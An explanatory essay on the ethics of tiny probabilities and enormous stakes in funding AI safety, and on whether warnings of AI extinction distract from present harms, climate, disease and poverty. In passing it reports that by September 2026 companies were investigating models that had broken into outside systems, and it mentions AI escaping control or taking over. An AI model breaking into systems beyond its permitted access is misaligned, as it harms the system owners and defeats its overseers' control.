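Advocates of AI safety usually reply that the comparison is wrong because the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, pointed out that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had invented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. Carey argued that Matthews's reasons for doubting that AI would be built or would be dangerous should leave the probability far closer to 50 percent than to 10^−50, and that Matthews had mistaken deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. Alexander agreed that the mugging was a shaky argument and wrote that the movement rarely relied on it, although the attendees whom Matthews quoted had done so.

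Carey's reply works against anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is as unlikely as the wizard's spell. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is already far too high for that comparison. But a donor also needs to estimate the chance that her own contribution prevents a catastrophe, and that chance can be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. At that rate, $1,000 has a 1 in 100 billion chance, and a researcher who costs $300,000 a year for 40 years, or $12 million in all, has a chance of about 1 in 8 million. These odds could be right even if the risk of catastrophe were 3 percent or 30 percent.

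In politics, people accept odds like the researcher's. Rob Wiblin, who spoke at the 2015 conference and is quoted by Carey, put the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone reject campaigning merely because it combined low odds with high stakes. If the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, a volunteer with a one in a million chance of deciding the result does $330,000 worth of good on average.

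The comparison supports a career in AI safety better than it supports a $1,000 gift, whose odds are 10,000 times worse than Wiblin's lowest figure. Campaigners can also check the margins of past elections to see how often a few votes matter. A million volunteers working together may well decide the result, so each can see herself as part of a group that will probably succeed. By Greaves and MacAskill's guess, a million donors who give $1,000 each still have only a 1 in 100,000 chance between them, so joining forces does much less to overcome the long odds.

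According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill compare longtermist work with wearing a seatbelt. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to buckle up. But someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years takes that risk a thousand times, for a total of about 0.1 percent, and across a country seatbelts save people every year. The comparison shows that acting on a one in a million chance can be sensible, but much of its appeal comes from repetition, which a single attempt to prevent extinction lacks.

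Asteroid defence is a closer comparison, because it will almost certainly never be needed in the lifetime of those who pay for it. If a giant asteroid has a one in a million chance of arriving this century, and a defence system would stop it half the time, the system saves about 4,150 of today's 8.3 billion people on average. At the lowest official US value of $7 million a life, the system is worth about $29 billion. At what it costs to save a life with bednets, it is worth only $12 million. A government could therefore justify a system priced between those two figures, but a donor should turn it down.

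Alexander answered Matthews with the example of asteroids. The yearly chance of a giant impact is far above 10^−65, and the argument about future lives applies to asteroids just as it does to AI, so adding zeros to the AI estimate doesn't get rid of that argument. Yet asteroid defence doesn't feel like paying a wizard. Astronomers have measured the odds of an impact, and if a telescope found an object on a collision course, the impact would become nearly certain, perhaps with years left to act. The wizard offers no evidence. AI safety work lies between the two, with some evidence but no measured odds.

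### Accepting, ignoring or capping long shots

A gamble with a tiny chance of success may be a bad choice even when that chance is well measured. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. The second saves ten people on average, and many donors would choose it. But a charity with a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27 people also saves ten on average, and choosing it means letting one person die while almost certainly saving no one.

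One option is to accept such bets. In decision theory, fanaticism means always preferring a tiny chance of a large enough gain to a modest gain that is certain. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) illustrates it with a donor who has $2,000. She can save one person from malaria or fund research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that funding it seems wrong to him intuitively, but he thinks people judge small probabilities badly. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Such errors are a reason to distrust the feeling that long shots are worthless, but they don't show that anyone should choose one over saving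 a life.

Kosonen gives a better argument for fanaticism, which involves a distant planet that nobody on Earth can affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people on Earth can choose between one extra happy life for certain and a 24 percent chance of five. The random draw that decides the gamble also determines how many happy lives there are on the distant planet. If the gamble would pay off, the planet has none. Otherwise it has one, two, three or four, each with an overall chance of 19 percent. The table gives the odds for the two planets together.

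| Total happy lives | If people on Earth choose the certain life | If they choose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 19% | 24% |

The gamble moves five percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best, so it is better overall. If events on the other planet are irrelevant to the choice, the gamble must also be better for Earth alone. With a large enough payoff and enough possible totals, the same construction works for any probability, however small. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to reject one of these steps, perhaps by letting a planet they can't affect influence what they do here.

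A version of this argument uses ancient Egypt instead of a planet, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends it against recent objections. But Kosonen also reports that when gambles have infinitely many possible results, the rule about irrelevant distant events contradicts the rule that a gamble with better odds throughout is the better one. Both rules look obvious, but at least one is false in general.

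Another option is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Monton (2019) defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who always maximize expected value can be very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death. With a threshold of one in a million, for example, a person owes the wizard nothing if the wizard's claim is less likely than that to be true.

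A rule for ignoring probabilities below some threshold is surprisingly hard to state. If a lottery has ten million tickets and a different prize for each, the probability of every prize may fall below the threshold, leaving nothing to compare. A giant asteroid might count over a thousand centuries, when its chance is about 0.1 percent, but not over one year, when its chance is 1 in 100 million. A more careful version ignores only the best and worst outcomes, and only when the combined probability of each group is below the threshold. This solves the lottery problem, but it ranks a chance of creating 10^80 lives no higher than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule still leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

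Ignoring small probabilities may not help opponents of longtermism much either. Kosonen (2023) considers whether it would undermine the view in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, and she concludes in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who ignore tiny probabilities should still be longtermists. The effect on AI work depends on which probability people compare with the threshold. A 3 percent chance of extinction passes any plausible threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, $1 billion of spending also passes on Greaves and MacAskill's guess, but a single researcher's career and a gift of $1,000 don't. If every donor applied the threshold to her own gift, nobody would give, even though their combined gifts would have passed. Applying it to the whole effort avoids that result, but someone then has to decide who belongs to the effort.

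A donor could also put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, for example by counting lives in full up to a trillion and ignoring any beyond that. The wizard's offer is then worth a ten-millionth of a life, far less than $10 of bednets. The $1,000 gift to AI safety, with its 1 in 100 billion chance, is worth ten lives, about thirty times as much as $1,000 of bednets. If the ceiling is ten billion lives, the gift is worth a tenth of a life, which is less than the bednets. Either ceiling makes the wizard's offer worth less than bednets, but the comparison between AI and malaria depends on where the donor sets it.

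### Why every way out has an unwelcome consequence

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every theory of how to weigh small probabilities has some implausible consequence. In its main example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so after *n* trades the ticket gives 10^n years with a probability of 0.999^n.

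The table lists the trades alongside some of the earlier odds. Only the odds are comparable, because the devil's rewards are much larger than anything AI work could offer.

| Trades | Chance that the ticket works | Similar odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | – |
| 693 | 50% | A coin toss |
| 6,900 | 0.1% | Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate for a $400 billion programme |
| 15,900 | 1 in 8 million | One researcher's career, on Greaves and MacAskill's guess |
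| 25,300 | 1 in 100 billion | A gift of $1,000, on the same guess |
| 50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 | – |

The ticket after ten trades is excellent, with a 99 percent chance of ten billion years. The ticket after 50,000 trades means almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas's reasoning has four steps:

1. Start with any good outcome that is certain.
2. Assume that a large enough increase in a reward can always make up for a slight fall in its probability.
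3. Repeat the trade until the probability is as small as you like. Each ticket is better than the one before.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The last ticket is therefore better than the certain outcome.

Anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to reject the assumption in step 2 or the principle in step 4. Beckstead and Thomas call it timid to reject the assumption and reckless to accept the conclusion, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

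Timid theories require turning down bets that look obviously good. Suppose a device has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. A modification would give it, when it operates, a 99 percent chance of saving ten times as many people and a 1 percent chance of saving one person fewer. Almost anyone would accept the change. After a thousand such changes, the device has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 people, and in the rare failure it saves nobody. Each change was an improvement, but in a case like this a timid theory can rank the final device no higher than the original.

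A ceiling on value has another odd result. If the universe already contains enough good to be close to the ceiling, further good adds little value. Whether it matters much to help the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could then depend on how well life went long ago in remote galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find that implausible, and someone who adopted a ceiling to protect the claims of the poor should find it especially unwelcome.

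Reckless theories have trouble with a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins 2 units of value if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is infinite, so on a reckless theory the game is better than any prize it can give, and she would rather hand back whatever she wins and play again. Reckless people would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however remote, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on a search for infinite value, because they can never be certain that such value is impossible.

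Someone who rejects step 4 can accept each trade without preferring the last ticket to the first. But someone whose preferences run in a circle might pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with what she had at the start. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject step 4, though they think their argument can reasonably make people more open to doing so.

Being unsure which theory is right doesn't necessarily protect a person from recklessness. Suppose she gives a reckless theory a 1 percent chance of being correct and handles moral doubt by maximizing expected value. The reckless theory puts no limit on the stakes, so with large enough rewards it outweighs all the others, and she has to act recklessly. She can avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, but then she ignores every other theory. In practice, people often don't follow expected value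 all the way. Alexander, who urged his readers to trust the mathematics, gave less than a third of his own donations to work on existential risk. He wrote that he couldn't justify this and called it "a sanity-preserving exception."

### Precaution and competing catastrophes

The precautionary approach, familiar from environmental policy, tries to avoid multiplying a catastrophe's probability by its harm. It holds that a society should guard against a possible catastrophe before anyone has proved that it is likely. This is sensible when there is one danger and a cheap safeguard. For example, a town doesn't need to know the exact chance of a flood before it clears its drains.

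The precautionary approach leads to conflicting recommendations when several catastrophes are possible. AI, an engineered plague and a nuclear war might each destroy humanity, so there is a case for putting any of them first, and precaution alone can't determine how to divide $1 billion among them. The safeguards can also conflict. Pausing AI might prevent a takeover, but it might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped the plague. A strict rule against taking any chance of catastrophe would therefore forbid both pausing and not pausing. Choosing between them requires estimating which disaster is more likely and how much each measure would help, which the approach was meant to make unnecessary.

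*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) proposes a test for hypotheses that combine a low probability with an enormous impact. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, had criticised the safety assessments of particle colliders around 2000. Some scientists had raised the possibility that collisions would create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. With 8.3 billion people alive, an upper limit of 2 × 10^−5 on the probability of such a disaster still allows for up to 166,000 expected deaths. Kent met resistance from colleagues even to the basic point that impact matters as well as probability.

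He is equally wary of the opposite mistake, in which many far-fetched hypotheses make rational decisions impossible. Before a large expected value sways anyone, he wants a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is at least as high. The wizard's offer fails this last test because, for everyone who might promise to save humanity for $10, it is easy to imagine someone else who would destroy it if you paid, and there is no evidence to favour either. The case for taking an AI catastrophe seriously is stronger because forecasters give it a probability well above most competing hypotheses, though it still has to be compared with pandemics and nuclear war.

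However, Kent's two bounds are not enough to rank the risks. If the probability is at least 1 in 1,000 and the impact is at most 8.3 billion deaths, their product, 8.3 million deaths, is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the expected toll. A fair comparison needs low and high estimates of both probability and impact.

Kent applies the test to a hypothesis of his own. New physics might make computers far more powerful, and he would prefer humans to discover it while they can still shape AI, before AI systems design themselves. He estimates a 1 percent chance that a new kind of measurement, beyond what quantum theory allows, would revolutionize AI in the medium term. He argues that even if his estimates were a thousand times too high, the stakes would justify research, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging required a large reduction in them. He asks whether the hypothesis still ranks high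 beside the known existential risks and the many other speculative ones, and concedes that he has no definitive answer. His table lists the credence and impact of each hypothesis, but not how much a research grant would change the outcome.

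## Dividing attention between AI and other emergencies

Someone who accepts a high estimate of the risk from AI still has to decide how much money, legislation and public attention it should get. Many critics think it already gets too much. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are better understood or already happening. These may be other problems with AI, such as surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, or problems outside AI, such as climate change, war, disease and poverty. Evidence about whether it distracts from the first group is of little use for judging whether it distracts from the second, and vice versa.

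### What the critics claim

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected to the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so attention gathers on a few topics. They also argued that rules written with superintelligence in mind may be poorly suited to other harms. For example, limits on the open release of models might stop an AI from escaping human control, but they could also make the technology less transparent and help a few companies monopolize it.

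Richards and colleagues compare AI with asteroids. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is unlikely, and spend the money on problems such as clean energy instead. The comparison shows that a terrible outcome need not be a top priority. But it applies to AI only if an AI catastrophe is similarly unlikely, and even the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI is 3,800 times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" without giving a number, so their view of priorities depends on a probability that is still disputed. They would still fund some research on that risk.

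Tim Miller, who co-directed a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, put it more bluntly in 2023. He told Information Age that treating AI "on the same level as climate change, nuclear war, and pandemics is ridiculous", because those "can happen tomorrow". He added that the harms AI already causes fall disproportionately on poor people and people of colour. Part of his case has dated, since he described the most powerful AI of the time as a predictor of word sequences, and by September 2026 companies were investigating models that had broken into outside systems. His point about timing still holds, because a nuclear war could be fought with the thousands of weapons that already exist, while nobody has built a superintelligence.

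In the same article the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who had signed the statement, replied that the biggest difference is that AI is "completely unregulated". No government would let private companies develop nuclear weapons for profit without oversight. Both he and Miller could be right, because Miller's objection is about how real the danger is and Goldstein's reply is about what extra effort can achieve. A new law may still do more good against a less certain danger if that danger is hardly regulated yet.

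Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, based their case on timing. They wrote that Covid was still spreading, that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They argued that signatories of the statement who thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres, and that those who thought the danger was distant should give more weight to harms that people can reduce now.

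Judging by the warnings of September 2026, more people in the industry would now accept the first half of that dilemma than in 2023. The second half doesn't account for how long a remedy takes. If a dam may burst in ten years and repairs take nine, the repairs are already urgent. Lazar and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want institutions that can handle new risks as researchers learn more about them. They would also discuss extreme risks without letting those dominate.

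AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, argues that the method of comparison itself creates the conflict. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025) objects that counting a nearly endless number of future people makes extinction outweigh any present harm, including violations of human rights. This fairly describes the strongest longtermist arguments, but it doesn't apply to people who count only the living. For them, even malaria outweighs AI on the superforecasters' estimate.

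Loi and colleagues also point to money and influence. Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people who worry about extinction have access to lawmakers. Showing that they distract lawmakers would also require a case in which lawmakers dropped a measure against present harms as a result.

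### Testing the claim against other AI harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into causal steps and questions each of them. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and leaves present harms unattended. Miller suspected as much, saying that companies had a "commercial motivation to overhype" their technology. But a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk attracted money, that would not prove that anyone neglected current harms. Such harms can damage companies' brands, so companies have a reason to care about them.

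The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (1,500 British, the rest American). Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

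The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February study (3,000 people) | May study (3,000) | June study (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
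| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it is the opposite of a distraction effect. The −0.42 fits the distraction claim but narrowly missed the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.051 against 0.05). It did not recur in the larger June study, but that study had no British participants, so it could not test whether the effect was real in Britain. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

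The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this result that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because participants saw a handful of headlines once, while the public has heard such warnings for years. People can also rate every harm on a list highly, whereas a parliament has to choose which bills to debate first. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, rightly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds and leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

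Some evidence of how institutions divided their attention comes from 2023, when extinction warnings first became prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement on extinction risk, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without saying over how many years. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the spring's warnings than before them, though searches for autonomous weapons fell.

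The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. An international meeting has reason to discuss dangers that no country can contain alone, but those other bodies may not have taken up what the summit left out.

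ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI, so bias and fairness might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. The evidence also covers only a few months, and foundations take months to decide on grants, so any shift in their priorities would show up later. The evidence rules out a collapse in concern about present harms in 2023, but not a gradual decline since then.

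### Testing it against climate, disease and poverty

Less research has examined whether AI competes with problems outside the field. One of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments asked how important other issues in society were, but they do not report the result in the main text of their article. Spending figures give some idea of how much AI work could displace other work. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety equals less than two hours of the world's spending on climate change. Even if every dollar had come from climate work, the loss would be too small to notice. The same sum is more than 3 percent of a year's spending on preventing the worst pandemics, so taking it from that field could do real damage.

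Displacement is most plausible where the same people decide between the causes. Effective altruists have a limited pool of donations and deliberately move money to whatever they think does the most good. Their support has shifted from poverty towards AI over the past decade, so a poverty charity that depends on them has reason to worry. A health ministry in a poor country probably does not, because its budget never came from these donors.

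Political attention is harder to trace than money. A minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on malaria, but she might otherwise have spent it on football stadiums. Richards and colleagues say that making AI extinction a global priority "necessarily" diverts attention from other AI harms and is likely to divert it from climate change and pandemics. They have not shown which subjects would get less attention, so neither claim follows from the fact that attention is limited.

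### Why the largest risk should not get everything

Even if AI is the larger danger, a budget should usually cover other dangers too, because each extra dollar spent on a danger achieves less than the one before (diminishing returns). Suppose one risk carries 100 million expected deaths and another 10 million, and every $1 billion spent on either risk halves its remaining expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and real returns may fall much more slowly. The table shows how many expected deaths each successive $1 billion would prevent.

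| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st $1 billion | 50 million | 5 million |
| 2nd | 25 million | 2.5 million |
| 3rd | 12.5 million | 1.3 million |
| 4th | 6.3 million | 0.6 million |
| 5th | 3.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 6th | 1.6 million | 0.2 million |
| 7th | 0.8 million | 0.1 million |

A government with $10 billion should spend each billion where it prevents the most deaths. The first four go to the larger risk. The fifth goes to the smaller risk, where it prevents 5 million deaths, compared with 3.1 million if spent on the larger. By the end, the larger risk gets $7 billion and the smaller gets $3 billion, which together prevent about 108 million deaths. Spending everything on the larger risk would prevent 99.9 million, about 8 million fewer. The larger risk is ten times the size of the smaller, but in the best split it gets little more than twice as much money.

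With only $4 billion, however, the government should spend it all on the larger risk. A donor with $1,000 should also give to only one cause, whichever is best at the moment, because her gift is too small to change the returns. The best cause depends on what others have already spent. If other funders have put $4 billion into the larger risk and nothing into the smaller, her money should go to the smaller. Someone who gives only to bednets may therefore agree completely with someone who gives only to AI safety about how the world should divide its money.

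The order can change if the larger risk is hard to reduce. Suppose that each $1 billion removes only 1 percent of what remains of the larger risk but still halves the smaller one. The first billion then prevents 1 million deaths if spent on the larger risk and 5 million if spent on the smaller. A government with $3 billion should spend all of it on the risk that is ten times smaller. For AI, nobody knows whether a billion dollars would remove half of the danger, 1 percent of it or none.

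Moving people between problems is harder than moving money. Suppose an epidemiologist would prevent ten expected deaths a year by working on pandemics but only two by working on AI, because she would have to learn a new field. A programmer might prevent eight through AI work and one through pandemic work. Together they would prevent eighteen deaths a year by staying in the fields they know, but only ten if both chose AI because it is the larger risk.

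Some measures reduce several dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens helps against both natural plagues and those designed with AI. Richards and colleagues suggest teaching people and building software to resist manipulation by AI, much as companies already do against email fraud. That would help protect people from scams today and make it harder for a future AI to get people to act on its behalf. A measure that prevents 3 million expected deaths from each of two risks does more good than one that prevents 5 million from a single risk, but a ranking that counts only one risk per measure would place it below the other.

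Reducing AI's present harms may lower existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe one possible route, in which human rights violations erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a global threat. They think this is about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, but they offer no estimate and say the argument needs more research. The 2022 paper also offers its analysis as only a first step. Both papers give someone who fears extinction a reason to support work on fairness and accountability, but neither shows how much of that work to fund.

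The benefits do not always overlap. The limits on open models that worry Richards and colleagues could reduce one danger but worsen another, and a government would then have to choose which danger to prioritize.

### Familiar dangers and new ones

Even among people who follow AI closely, many believe that known threats should come first. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent researchers and executives. In the September 2026 version, five speakers argue that other catastrophes outweigh the existential risk from AI. According to the models' summary, they consider climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and conflict involving AI near-certain or at least more credible than an AI takeover, which they see as speculative or distant,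 so they think the other threats should get resources first. Another four say that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out more concrete concerns.

The argument about known threats does not establish where extra effort would do the most good. As the budget example shows, that is not always the more credible danger. The list also includes conflict involving AI, so some of these speakers may be ranking one AI danger above another.

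The December 2025 version of the study compared 1,118 pairs of opposing arguments to find where optimists and pessimists about extinction first disagree. About 37 percent of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, such as whether designers can control how an AI behaves, and 27 percent were about forecasts. Only about 1 percent were moral, although moral claims made up 15 percent of the premises. This suggests that people who put known threats first usually care about the same things as those who put AI first. But each argument appears in many pairs, so a few speakers can strongly affect the percentages. Academics and technology executives also made up more than 60 percent of those who discussed AI risk. A group with more critics like Crary, who rejects the whole method of adding up well-being, might well have had more moral disagreements.

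James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that AI causes such concern because people do not understand it or feel in control of it. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he said. People regard flying as more dangerous than driving, for example, although it is safer. Research that Truong and colleagues cite supports him. Ordinary people judge a risk largely by how much dread it inspires, which depends on whether it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic or a threat to future generations. Extinction by AI has all three features. Experts' judgements follow the expected number of deaths more closely.

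Hammitt's explanation does not show that the fear is mistaken. We know from crash records that people overestimate the danger of flying, but we have no comparable record for superintelligence. Hammitt also says that people put up with dangers they know. Malaria, for example, rarely makes headlines in rich countries. If familiarity leads people to neglect it, they should correct for that whatever they decide about AI.

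Others think that people neglect AI because it is unfamiliar. Six of the podcast speakers argued that people do not grasp the danger and that the lack of a past catastrophe makes them complacent. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that people struggle to grasp it partly because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, but concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. That weakens the distraction claim, since a message that fails to mobilize people is unlikely to draw them away from another cause. It also suggests that campaigners who fear extinction might win more support by talking about nearer harms.

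These accounts can be reconciled, because a new danger can frighten people and fill the news without changing what they do. Hammitt describes fear, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe a lack of action. Neither account shows whether society devotes too much or too little attention to AI.

Oren Etzioni worries more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI because he thinks dangerous AI is "very far away", whereas deadly viruses already exist. History supports him on disasters that kill millions, since Covid did so and no AI has. But forecasters disagree with him about disasters with higher death tolls. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI more likely than either natural or engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and far more likely to cause extinction. His comparison therefore supports preparing for pandemics, but gives little reason to ignore the worst that AI might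 do.

Broad and Metz's article shows how hard it is to keep such dangers in proportion. It reports that a gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life. But anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so somebody would have to deliver a dose to everyone on Earth. The article also reports that scientists rate the threat of a pandemic that wipes out most people as "low, if not zero", and then cites Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe. If that catastrophe were extinction, a 1 in 30 chance would mean about 277 million expected deaths.
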